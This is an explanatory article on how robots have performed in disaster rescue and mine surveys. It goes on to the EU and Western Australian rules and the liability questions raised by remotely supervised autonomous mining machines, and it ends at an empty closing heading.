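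About 80 per cent of survivors in urban disasters lie on the surface of the rubble or in plain view, where rescuers can find them without a robot. Only 20 per cent come from the interior, although most of the victims are often there. This gap is the main argument for small robots that can crawl into a collapse, but they could save fewer people than it suggests, because people in the interior are also the most likely to die at once.

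Robots still do only a small part of rescue work. People with hand-powered tools do most of it, according to *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024), a review of how rescuers and robots work together.

### Why a disaster site is harder than a mine

Rescuers usually have none of the advantages of a mine with driverless trucks, where the operator has surveyed the roads, installed a network, trained the staff and moved people out of the way. In a collapsed building, a floor plan does not show the gaps between the fallen floors, and the steel in the rubble blocks radio signals.

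Rescue teams also get little practice with robots. A bomb squad may use its robot several times a month, but a rescue team may go out only a few times a year, perhaps with a prototype it has never seen. "Real disasters are infrequent, and every one is different," Robin Murphy, who directed the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue in the United States, told Communications of the ACM.

The biggest difference at a disaster site is that someone may be trapped beside the machine. Rescuers send a robot into a collapsed house because they think a person is inside, so they can't keep everyone out of an exclusion zone as a mine can. The people moving rubble must also work more slowly than they would at a construction site, because shifting the wrong slab can crush a survivor underneath.

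Smaller robots can start work sooner. If a robot fits in one or two backpacks, rescuers can carry it over the debris and down a ladder straight away. They can't bring in a machine strong enough to lift concrete until somebody has cleared a path for it.

### Small robots in rubble and mines

The first robots reached the World Trade Center in New York by 4 pm on 11 September 2001 and went into the rubble around midnight. Responders had 17 models to choose from and took only the most portable, rugged and easy to use. They teleoperated these robots through gaps less than a metre wide, too small for a person or a dog, and through gaps up to two metres wide that were still on fire. They found about ten sets of remains with the robots' cameras, 7 to 20 metres down, but no survivors. As of 2006, Murphy and colleagues knew of no disaster in which a robot had found a survivor.

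Nobody could have entered most of those gaps, so the robots rarely spared a rescuer from going in. They extended the search to new places, much as the telescopic device at Fukushima collected debris that no person could have reached.

One of the robots was controlled by radio. During a seven-minute run, its operator saw only a black screen for 100 seconds, and then the link failed completely. This made the robot stop deep in the rubble, and its safety rope broke when the crew tried to pull the robot out. Murphy and colleagues recommend a communications cable strong enough to serve as the safety rope. Someone has to manage the cable, and at the World Trade Center more than half of that work was helping the robot into a better position or retrieving it.

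Two deployments in 2005 show how much a ground robot's performance depends on the floor. After a mudslide at La Conchita in California, a dog indicated that there might be a victim in a crushed house. A tracked robot went in through a narrow gap, but a root lodged in one track and pulled it off. In a second house the robot lost a track on thick carpet. The two runs lasted two and four minutes. Later that year, after Hurricane Katrina, a Florida rescue team used the same model to search the ground floor of an apartment building in Biloxi, Mississippi, that was unsafe to enter. The robot worked on the smooth linoleum floor and spared someone from having to go in. The team concluded that nobody was trapped there.

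An explosion at the Sago coal mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners in January 2006 and filled the tunnels with carbon monoxide and methane, so a spark from a machine could have set off another explosion. The federal mine safety agency sent in a bomb-disposal robot that weighed more than 500 kilograms and had an enclosure to keep it from igniting the gas. It travelled about 700 metres of the roughly three kilometres to the miners before getting stuck on rails.

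At the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah in 2007, rescuers tried to lower a robot through a borehole to look for six miners trapped about 450 metres down. A robot hanging on its cable can spin out of control, and at the bottom it has to pass through the steel mesh that holds up the roof. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) reports that all four runs failed. The robot met a blockage in the hole, and the mesh caught its cable and trapped it on the way back. According to a later article in Scientific American, only one robot reached the mine floor, where debris stopped it after a couple of metres.

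Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* reported that the six miners and three rescuers died. The rescuers were digging through the tunnels towards the miners when the coal walls burst. A robot with a camera could not have done that digging. At best, it might have shown that nobody was left to save, giving managers a reason to stop.

### Why the robots failed

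Murphy later reviewed 34 disasters. In an interview published as *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, she said the available data included 13 failures that ended a robot's mission, and that human error accounted for about 51 per cent of cases. The percentage presumably covers a larger set that includes less serious failures, since six of the 13 would be 46 per cent and seven would be 54.

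She traces the human errors to the robots' designers. La Conchita fits this explanation because the robot's tracks came from a design for smooth ventilation ducts, and neither the manufacturer nor the rescue centre had tested them in realistic conditions. A robot for searching crushed houses ought to survive roots, but an incident report would have made an operator who steered over one look careless. Designers also tend to put the batteries where they keep a robot stable, which can make them very slow to change in the field.

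Reliability was poor even without such mistakes. By 2004, ground robots were running for an average of 20 hours between physical failures, compared with the 96 hours that the American military had proposed as a minimum. If failures occur at a constant rate,

chance of lasting a shift = e^(−shift length ÷ average time between failures).

A robot that runs for an average of 20 hours before failing has a 55 per cent chance of lasting a 12-hour shift, and one that averages 96 hours has an 88 per cent chance. With two of the less reliable robots, the chance that at least one lasts the shift is 80 per cent, and teams did take two or three. But this is true only if the robots fail independently, and two robots of the same design will probably fail on the same wet soil.

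These figures are about 20 years old, and today's robots should do better. Test results may still overstate their performance. Practice rubble piles often contain less metal than a real collapse does, so radios and sensors work better in training than they will at a disaster site.

### Would a second operator help?

*Up from the Rubble* reports the often-repeated finding by Murphy's group that two ground robot operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim than one working alone. Engineers had generally assumed that one person could both drive the robot and look through its camera, but the group came to disagree. It drew its lessons from data on three disasters and nine field exercises.

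The size of the effect depends on whether "nine times more likely" compares probabilities or odds. If it compares probabilities, a lone operator found the victim in at most 11 per cent of searches, because a pair cannot succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. If it compares odds, a lone operator who succeeded half the time would succeed 90 per cent of the time with a partner. Murphy and colleagues cite the result as a ninefold increase in performance but do not describe the comparison.

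A related study suggests a reason for the effect. *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) describes observations of 28 robot operators. Those who talked more with their teammates about the task had better situation awareness and found the victim more often. Talking may have helped them, but skilled operators may also talk more, and an operator who has spotted something has more to talk about. The study did not compare one person with two, so it does not establish the size of the effect.

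Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, came closer to an experiment. Twenty-five pairs of rescue workers searched a rubble pile for mannequins, with or without a shared view from the robot's camera, and either side by side or apart. Pairs did better with the shared view, but the result was only just statistically significant, and differences between the two exercise sites made it harder to interpret. Working apart made no significant difference to the number of mannequins found. Because everyone worked in pairs, this study does not show how a lone operator would have done either.

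The way operators spend their time seems to strengthen the case for a second person. Ground robots in collapsed buildings moved only 51 per cent of the time. In a separate study of a rescue exercise, Burke, Murphy and colleagues found that operators spent much more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They had trouble relating what the robot showed them to their understanding of the site, and asked teammates for the missing information. A faster robot or a better autopilot would not solve this. In the Uncrewed Systems article *Professor Robin Murphy*, Murphy said that her group had first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but learned from experience that people and robots had to work together.

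A second operator therefore seems worth having, though the improvement will probably be less than ninefold. If the second person can watch from outside the danger area, as the results for separated teams suggest, adding them increases human exposure only slightly. Somebody handling a cable at the edge of the rubble is more exposed.

### Ten robots in a collapsed limestone mine

Early on 13 August 2021, a supervisor at a limestone mine near Crab Orchard, Tennessee, heard a noise that reminded him of rain coming off the pillars, and ordered everyone out. *How robots helped a collapsed mine get back in operation* (Wessling, 2022) reports that the mine had accounted for all its workers by 6.40 and collapsed 20 minutes later. *Massive Pillar Collapses in U.S. Underground Limestone Mines* (Rumbaugh, Mark and Kostecki, 2022) describes what is evidently the same mine. About 40 of the rock pillars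 holding up the roof gave way, and the air they displaced left the entrances at roughly 190 to 290 kilometres an hour, but nobody was hurt.

The mine's owner needed to know whether the rest of the mine would stand, and looked for a company that could survey the tunnels without sending anyone in. Callum MacDermid, an engineer at Australian Droid + Robot (ADR), told Losasso, who wrote about the survey in *World Mining Frontiers*, that some companies quoted six to nine months for development, but ADR already had a fleet and offered to arrive in under a month. ADR brought ten eight-wheeled robots, which operators drove with ordinary game controllers.

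The collapse had put the mine's radio system out of action, and the system could not have carried video anyway. ADR's team drove one robot in, parked it as a relay, drove the next one past it and carried on. The video came back through 10 to 12 such links. If each link works for a fraction *a* of the time and they fail independently,

chance that a chain of *n* links works = *a*ⁿ.

With 12 links that each work 99 per cent of the time, the operator would have a picture 89 per cent of the time. A network that can route around a failed link does better, but it needs spare robots along the way.

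Operators also got lost, because the mine is a grid of similar pillars and after a kilometre they could not keep count. They solved this by matching the shape of a pillar on the live laser scan to its shape on the mine's map. This worked because most of the mine still looked like the map, an advantage that rescuers in a collapsed building do not have. It also depended on the map being accurate, and Rumbaugh and colleagues warn that maps of old workings can be inaccurate.

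The survey took six days and reached 1.7 or 1.8 kilometres into the mine, depending on the account. Robohub's *Automated mining inspection against the odds* (2022) states that this distance was horizontal, though ADR calls the survey the deepest remote inspection of its kind. The rock above the collapsed area was about 120 metres thick.

People drove the ground robots and interpreted the results. None of the published accounts describes a learned system deciding where it was safe to walk. Rumbaugh and colleagues also mention autonomous mapping drones, which may have relied on programmed navigation, learned software or both.

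Laser scans probably supported the decision better than video did. A slender pillar is weaker than a squat one, and a widely used American design method asks for

pillar width ÷ pillar height ≥ 0.8.

The pillars in the collapsed area were about 11 metres wide at their narrowest and 24 to 27 metres high, a width-to-height ratio of 0.40 to 0.45. A robot can measure both dimensions from a distance, but it has more difficulty measuring the condition of the rock inside, and pillars can collapse with little warning. Measurements also protect people only if someone acts on them, and engineers had already measured and photographed these pillars in a 2005 stability study.

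Workers stayed out of the mine for months, until its operator had examined the tunnels remotely and judged them stable. Workers then went in to restore power and communications. The robots replaced people only for the first entry, when nobody knew whether the roof would hold.

Nobody was missing, but if miners had been trapped, robots that arrived within a month would have been no use to them. Keeping robots in the mine would shorten the wait. In October 2025 ADR introduced a docking station where the same model can stay underground, charge itself and have its sensors cleaned, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The company is selling it mainly for routine inspections, which otherwise interrupt production. A robot kept underground could also start surveying the mine within minutes of a collapse, if it still worked and could communicate.

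### Excavators with nobody in the cab

A small robot can look under a landslide's debris, but clearing the debris takes excavators, bulldozers and dump trucks. Japan has operated these machines remotely since the eruption of Mount Unzen on the island of Kyushu, where a torrent of hot gas and ash killed 43 people in June 1991. Rain kept washing loose rock down the mountain afterwards, and the authorities had to dig out the basins that trapped it, but the area was too dangerous for drivers. The construction ministry asked contractors for machines that could break up boulders while their operators stayed at least 100 metres away, and trials began in 1994. Contractors later built dams at Unzen by remote control, and after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes they used unmanned machines below a large landslide near the town of Aso.

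Unmanned construction is teleoperation on a large scale. Each operator sits in a cabin outside the danger area and watches video from the machine and from camera vehicles parked around the site. The views from these vehicles help the operator judge depth, which a camera on the machine shows poorly. A system that uses satellite positioning can also display the planned shape of the ground next to the bucket. This is programmed assistance, since the system only compares a measured position with a drawing.

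Unmanned construction removes far more exposure than a rubble robot does, because drivers would otherwise spend weeks under an unstable slope. People are still exposed when they refuel or repair the machines, or recover one that is bogged down. Crews can reduce this exposure by driving machines that still move to a safe place for servicing.

The work also takes longer. At the 80 per cent productivity that Lu and colleagues measured, a ten-hour dig takes 12 and a half hours. At a hypothetical 50 per cent, it would take 20. On a dam at Unzen, the delay only adds to the cost, but an extra ten hours could be fatal for someone buried in a house.

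A second reason for caution when people may be alive in the debris is that remote operators may not know when the bucket has hit something. Remote loader operators in mines had trouble telling when it touched the ground, and an excavator operator with the same difficulty could push through the roof of a gap with a survivor inside. Rescuers therefore still have good reason to dig the last few metres themselves. Remote machines are most useful where only the drivers would be in danger, such as when clearing the road to a collapsed village or stabilising the slope above it.

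### What two contests tested

The roboticist Sven Behnke told Horizon in 2019 that the robots available at the time of the Fukushima disaster were very basic and largely ineffective. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded to the disaster with a contest for robots that could work in places built for people.

Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators worked out of sight of the course. Once a robot was indoors, the fast link that carried pictures cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time, while a very slow link stayed open. Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under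 45 minutes.

Operators could not steer every movement when the interruptions left them without a picture. Most teams therefore used assisted control, in which the robot planned and carried out a short action, such as reaching for a handle, while a person chose the goal and checked the result. Many robots fell, and teams that reviewed their runs blamed operators' mistakes as well as hardware and software faults. An operator who sent a command to continue one step too early could make a robot fall even if its balance software was working correctly.

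Researchers also used the finals to study the operators. Boston Engineering (2022) calls this the industry's most extensive study of how autonomy affects teams of people and robots. The evaluators examined how the method of control related to the number of attempts and the speed at each task, and how the amount of data sent over the link related to autonomy. They also tried to predict each team's performance from its interface, strategy and training.

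The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, was closer to a search. In the final, held in an underground cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, each team had an hour to find objects on a course it had not seen. The objects included backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins, and a find counted only if the team reported its location to within five metres. AppleMagazine's *Autonomous Robots Prepped For Cave Search And Rescue Mission* (2021) reported that a single operator might direct a dozen robots. The robots therefore had to choose most of their own routes. Teams typically used trained models to recognise the objects and conventional planning software to decide where the robots went next.

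The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 of a possible 40 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. This was impressive for one person and a few robots in an unknown tunnel, but in a rescue it would mean that 17 of the 40 things worth finding had been missed. Because the number of reports was limited, the supervisor had to check the images the robots sent back and decide which ones to believe, as well as keep the robots moving. The machines-per-supervisor formula leaves out this checking.

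Robots face easier conditions in contests than in disasters. The organisers promised that there was something to find and a way to reach it, and teams knew the list of objects and arrived on schedule with rested operators.

More recent systems use newer AI. In May 2026 the Chinese company DEEP Robotics and the emergency department of Zhejiang province held a reconnaissance and rescue drill in a mine tunnel, using a robot with wheels on its legs. Global Times reports that the robot combines an onboard computer with large language models, but does not explain what the models are used for. They might turn a spoken order into a route or summarise camera footage, but neither would help the robot climb over a fallen roof. The company supplied the account, and a drill in a prepared tunnel is weaker evidence than a real search. In the same month, rescuers at the Liushenyu mine spent more than ten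 hours searching underground themselves.

### When a robot saves someone an entry

A robot's search spares an entry only if it allows rescuers to decide against going in. If the robot finds a survivor, people have to enter anyway, though they will know better where to go and what is in the way. If it sees too little, they also have to enter, and they have lost time. For a group of similar spaces,

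entries with robots = spaces − spaces the robots clear + entries to recover robots.

Suppose 10 of 100 damaged flats contain a victim. If robots can clear 60 per cent of the 90 empty flats, rescuers can skip 54. They would enter the other 46 and perhaps make 5 more entries to retrieve stuck robots, for a total of 51 entries instead of 100. But if the floors are like those at La Conchita, the robots might clear only 9 flats and get stuck in 10. Rescuers would then make 101 entries, one more than without robots.

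Teams can avoid the risk of retrieving robots by deciding in advance never to go in for one. MacDermid took this view at the limestone mine. If a rock had crushed one of his machines, he said, "that's great. Because that could have been a person." This is the right rule for a machine that is worth far less than a life, but it has limits, because a dead robot can block the only borehole, and if a robot parked as a relay fails, the team loses its link to every robot further in.

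A typical robot run lasts about 20 minutes. A failed run causes little delay if the team is working on another building in the meantime, but if the team is waiting at the door, each failure delays it in reaching everyone still on its list. Robots are therefore most useful where people cannot or should not enter yet, such as a burning void, a mine full of gas or a tunnel whose roof may still be moving. After an earthquake that has damaged thousands of small houses, a dog can often check a building in less time than a robot needs to get inside.

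### Who decides that nobody is there?

If a rescue team sees, hears or smells any sign of a survivor, a second team checks before anyone starts to dig. If the first team finds no sign, it only marks when it searched the space and what it found, then moves on. This makes sense when a person or a dog has been through the whole room, but it is riskier when a camera a few centimetres above the floor has seen only part of it.

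How much a negative search proves can be estimated. Let *p* be the chance that someone is in the space before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would reveal a person who was there. If the operator sees nobody,

chance that someone is still there = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

The value of *d* is roughly the share of the space the camera covers multiplied by the chance that the operator recognises a person in the picture. If the camera covers 75 per cent of a room and the operator recognises 80 per cent of the victims it shows, *d* is 60 per cent.

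| Chance of a victim before the search | After a partial search (*d* = 60 per cent) | After a thorough search (*d* = 90 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 15 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 38 per cent | 13 per cent |

A partial search may be enough to send the team elsewhere when an ordinary flat shows no sign of life, but it leaves too much doubt when a dog has indicated a victim, as at La Conchita. A second run along the same path helps less than the formula suggests, because the robot misses the same corners.

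Operators will also tend to overestimate *d*. Dust from a collapse turns people and rubble the same grey. Flood survivors may be in an attic or may have shut themselves in a cupboard, where a robot on the ground floor will not find them. Murphy and colleagues note that even when a victim is in view, rescuers lack a reliable sensor for determining from a distance whether an unconscious person is alive.

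The incident's commanders should decide when a search is complete, rather than the robot's operator. The operator knows where the camera went, but the commanders also know whether neighbours reported someone missing, how the search dog responded and which other buildings still need searching. At La Conchita, searchers spent several days looking for six people who turned out to be on holiday in another state. The information that ended the search came from outside the rubble, where even a perfect robot would not have found it.

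Commanders can weigh a robot's result properly only if the report says what the robot searched. They can base a decision on "ground floor, two of three rooms, no view behind the sofa" but not on "clear". After the World Trade Center response, Murphy and colleagues recommended that control units record and replay video. A second person can then check the footage of an empty room in a few minutes without going near it, which gives a negative result some of the scrutiny that a possible find already receives.

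A decision to send people back in needs the same care. At the limestone mine, the operating company judged the mine stable and also had the most to gain from reopening it. An outside engineer could use the laser scans to check that judgement pillar by pillar, but only where the machines had scanned.

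## What the law requires a remote supervisor to see, and who answers for harm

The limestone mine's operator chose for itself how much of the tunnels it needed to see before sending people back in. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers of autonomous machines sold in the European Union to give a remote supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing.

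The regulation applies to companies that make, import or sell machines. A mining company that only uses them has separate duties as an employer. After an accident, a court may have to decide which company's failure caused the harm, and whether the supervisor shares the blame.

### What the manufacturer must provide

The directive that the regulation replaces assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The regulation adds the role of supervisor, for someone who oversees machinery that can perform its essential safety functions without constant involvement from an operator. A person who steers a machine from a desk still counts as its driver, so the operator of a semi-autonomous loader would switch between the legal roles of driver and supervisor during every trip.

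Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a supervisory function that meets these conditions:

- The supervisor receives enough information for a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area.
- The information alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
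- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- The machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

The last condition can be met while the supervisor is looking at another machine, because the regulation defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance. At Wilpinjong, the desk was on and showing the dozer's pictures when the dozer hit the excavator. The requirement for alerts would have made more difference there, because the dozer could not detect the excavator and so could not warn anyone about it.

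Read literally, the visibility condition also bars a supervisor from stopping a machine remotely when the cameras fail, which is when a stop may be most urgent. The lawmakers presumably wanted to prevent people from starting or moving machines they cannot see. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the machine stop automatically when the video fails.

The regulation already requires something similar of remote-controlled machines. They must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The regulation gives no figure for that time, although a haul truck can travel more than ten metres in a second.

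The machine's control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's command. The machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. An enclosed zone alone would not have protected the excavator driver at Wilpinjong, who had to work inside it.

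Some of the regulation's general requirements address other weaknesses in the Australian cases. When a machine has to move with a protective device disabled, the operator must normally hold down a control throughout, and the machine may make hazardous movements only under reduced-risk conditions. A rule like this would restrict the 30-second override on Wilpinjong's dozers. The regulation also prohibits a restored connection from making a machine start unexpectedly, as the Fortescue truck did in 2019.

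None of these requirements limits how many machines one person may supervise. The closest is a rule on ergonomics, under which manufacturers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Watching several machines through a night shift requires that kind of concentration, so a manufacturer should have to show that supervisors can rely mostly on alerts. But the mine decides how many machines to give each person. The European Union lets its member states set the rules for protecting workers who use machinery.

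### Learned safety functions and excluded machines

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves before selling them, but an independent body must take part if a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Conventional devices that detect people are on a less strict list, and their manufacturers can do their own assessment if they follow the appropriate standards.

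The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a trained model that its developer has locked. For example, a locked neural network might decide whether a shape in front of a truck is a person. That network could avoid independent assessment if "self-evolving" covers only software that continues to learn in service, but would need it if the term also covers behaviour learned in training.

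The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because locking a model prevents further changes but doesn't show how it will respond to an unfamiliar image. The narrower reading fits the words better, and manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer it. For software that clearly evolves, the manufacturer must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and prevent any change to settings or rules, including during learning, that could create a hazard.

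Haul trucks, loaders, dozers and shearers generally fall under the regulation, but mine winding gear, which hoists people and ore up a shaft, does not. The regulation also excludes machinery for nuclear installations, but only if compliance could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. A glovebox arm might be excluded if a compulsory stop could endanger the container. Its user would then depend on nuclear law, supported by non-binding guidance on AI.

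Some rules for underground machines still assume that people are close by. For example, operators moving powered roof supports must have the shelter of a support already in place. This rule protects someone at the coal face but is irrelevant to an operator in a surface control room.

### How the AI Act now fits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain products that need independent assessment, and sets requirements for the AI's risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply directly to machinery, which would have given manufacturers a second set of duties. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act.

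The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the January 2027 start date for the rest of the regulation, so the regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems could apply for about 18 months without the more detailed AI requirements.

In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act where these exist. Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warned that a lack of standards would not excuse manufacturers from assessing risks. It added that manufacturers would also have to consider the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

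The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), welcomed the change because manufacturers would no longer need two conformity assessments. It estimates that this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* agrees that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions and that workers can die if it fails.

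The objection is premature as a criticism of what manufacturers must do, because the Commission has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and may yet do so. It is stronger when applied to employers. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also requires employers to inform workers before introducing such a system.

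These duties no longer apply when the AI is high-risk because it is part of a machine, and they are not among the provisions the Commission must carry over. If an employer puts an untrained supervisor in charge of eight trucks, the supervisor will have to rely on general workplace safety law.

The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component. Software intended only to assist users or improve performance does not perform a safety function just because it is inside a machine. But a component is still a safety component if its failure endangers people.

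Software that draws a box around each person on a supervisor's screen should count as a safety component, even if its manufacturer describes it as user assistance. Supervisors who get used to the boxes may overlook a person without one, so a failure to draw a box would put that person in danger.

### Western Australia's code and the international standard

Western Australia has had rules specifically for autonomous mining for more than a decade. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) divides responsibility between system builders, who design and supply the technology, and system operators, who use it. Builders should specify what communications equipment the mine must provide and tell the mine about any remaining risks. Operators should assess the site, train everyone there, audit the equipment they supply, and investigate incidents.

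The code recommends separating driverless and manned traffic and designing systems to fail to a safe state. Its overall goal is that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one could reasonably be, even if it loses communications. The published comparisons of haul trucks are too limited to show that a mine has met this goal.

The code is not law, and most of its provisions are recommendations. But a court can use it as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and what precautions were reasonably practicable. An inspector can also refer to it when ordering a mine to make improvements. A mine may use another method if it protects people at least as well.

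The code's main weakness for remote supervisors is its scope, which excludes remote operations centres, purely remote-controlled systems and underground coal mines. A control room in Perth could therefore fall outside the code even when it supervises trucks that the code covers. Under the code, mines should consider how people respond to warnings, but its main chapters set no minimum for what a supervisor must be able to see.

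The code also appears to be out of date. The regulator's web page for it, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, was last updated in February 2025, but it lists no revision of the code and still refers to mine safety legislation from 1994. The state proclaimed its new Work Health and Safety Act in March 2022, according to WorkSafe WA's *ThinkSafe vol. 4 no. 1* (2022). ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an official listing for businesses, places the code under the new Act, so mines evidently still have to take it into account.

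The Work Health and Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2026) record a December 2025 discussion of a proposed information sheet on developing autonomous systems safely in all kinds of workplaces. Its supporters want a format that is easy to update because the technology is changing quickly. That is sensible, but an information sheet would probably carry less weight in court than an approved code.

The 2015 code lists an international standard, ISO 17757, as still under development. The International Organization for Standardization has since published it, and the 2019 edition covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, together with the systems and infrastructure they depend on. This scope reflects how accidents happen better than a rule about the machine alone, because a faulty map or network can cause an accident even when the truck is sound.

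The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In Western Australia, a mine could rely on the standard instead of the code if the standard offered equal or better protection. In the EU, the Commission must have recognised a standard for this purpose before following it creates a legal presumption that a machine complies. Even then, a standard describes good engineering and does not determine who pays when something goes wrong.

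### One accident and five parties

Suppose a driverless truck is working in an EU mine in March 2029, and a remote supervisor oversees it and five others. The truck detects something on the road and stops. The supervisor opens the truck's camera view, sees an empty road and sends the start command.

Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a truck on a screen, and the picture is six seconds old. In that time, a surveyor has walked in front of the truck. The truck's learned detection software, updated two weeks earlier, classes the surveyor as dust, so the truck moves forward and breaks the surveyor's leg. The network contractor had moved a radio mast that morning, and nobody had told the supervisor about the surveyor.

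| Party | Contribution to the accident | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Mine operator | Gave one person six trucks and let the surveyor in without telling the supervisor | Protect workers and coordinate with other employers on the site |
| Truck manufacturer | Built a truck that accepted a start command based on an old picture | Meet the Machinery Regulation; answer for a defective truck |
| Software supplier | Issued an update that made detection worse | Answer for a defective component |
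| Network contractor | Moved the mast without checking the video delay | Meet its contract and take reasonable care |
| Supervisor | Sent the start command | Take care of others as far as possible, in line with training and instructions |

The surveyor could claim under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product. If the court finds both the truck manufacturer and the software supplier liable, the surveyor can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can then settle how to divide it.

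The claim against the manufacturer looks strongest. The Machinery Regulation allows a remote start only when the supervisor can see the working area, and a six-second-old picture hardly meets that condition. A simple programmed rule could have rejected any start command based on a picture more than half a second old. Under the directive, a court presumes a product defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, but blaming the network would not help much, because the regulation requires that a faulty wireless connection not create a hazard.

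The software supplier might argue that the manufacturer had tested and approved the update. That could help the supplier recover money from the manufacturer, but it would not defeat the surveyor's claim if the update was defective. If the mine installed the software without the manufacturer's approval, the mine might take on a manufacturer's duties, as a company does when it substantially modifies a machine. However, the European Union counts a safety-related change as substantial only if it requires certain new protective measures. Lawyers could dispute whether an update that weakens detection without anyone noticing requires them.

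It is harder to say whether the directive covers the network contractor. The directive covers some digital services that a product needs to function, but its introductory text excludes internet access. A mine's private radio network doesn't fit clearly into either category. The contractor would more likely face a claim for breach of contract or negligence, and its best defence would be that nobody had given it a maximum delay. Under the Western Australian code, the system builder should specify what the network has to do and the mine should audit it, which would weaken this defence.

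The mine operator's duties come mainly from workplace safety law. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and to coordinate when several employers share a site. The operator should therefore have told the supervisor about the surveyor, and should have been able to justify assigning six trucks to one person. If the surveyor is the operator's own employee, accident insurance may largely replace the surveyor's right to sue the operator, as it does in Germany and France, which would make the product claim even more important.

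In Western Australia, the mine would probably owe a duty to the surveyor regardless of who employed them. HWL Ebsworth's *WA safety update* describes a case in which a business called R.G.R. owed a duty to a member of the public on a public road as well as to its own workers. Safety Solutions' *WA launches Mine Safety Management System code of practice* explains that a mine operator must also have a safety management system in place before mining begins. If that system had no procedure for telling supervisors about people on foot, the omission would be evidence against the mine.

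### Which records would decide the case

Much of this depends on whether the surveyor can prove that the picture was six seconds old. An investigator would compare the time at which the truck's camera took the picture with the time at which the desk displayed it. If the two clocks disagree,

true delay = measured delay ± clock error.

If the measured delay is six seconds and the clocks could differ by four, the true delay was between two and ten seconds. If the clocks could differ by seven seconds, the records would not prove that there was any delay. Synchronising the clocks costs little and could determine who has to pay for the harm.

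The Machinery Regulation requires the control system to be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.

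These logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That wording doesn't give an injured person access to them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It is debatable whether "exclusively" limits what a court can order.

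The one-year retention period for decision data is a more practical problem. The directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue, from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. If the surveyor sues in September 2030, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the decision data six months earlier. The version log would survive until 2034, but it would show only that an update took place. An engineer could rerun the old software to see how it classed the surveyor, but only if someone had kept both the software and the sensor data.

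Neither logging requirement mentions the supervisor's screen. The other logs would show that the truck stopped for an obstacle and that the supervisor told it to go, which looks careless without a recording to show that the screen displayed an empty road. The Western Australian code recommends logging changes to the control system, operating practices and parameters, but its main chapters do not mention recording the screen either.

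Mines should therefore record supervisors' screens and the time each picture was taken, and preserve every related record as soon as someone is hurt. Supervisors may reasonably object to an employer watching everything they do. Deleting the recordings after a few weeks unless there has been an incident would address much of that objection and still protect a supervisor who acted sensibly.

The mine should also keep staffing records that show how many trucks the supervisor was overseeing, how long the shift had lasted and how many alerts had arrived in the previous hour. Otherwise, there will be detailed evidence of the supervisor's last decision but little about the conditions in which the supervisor made it.

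### Does the supervisor take the blame?

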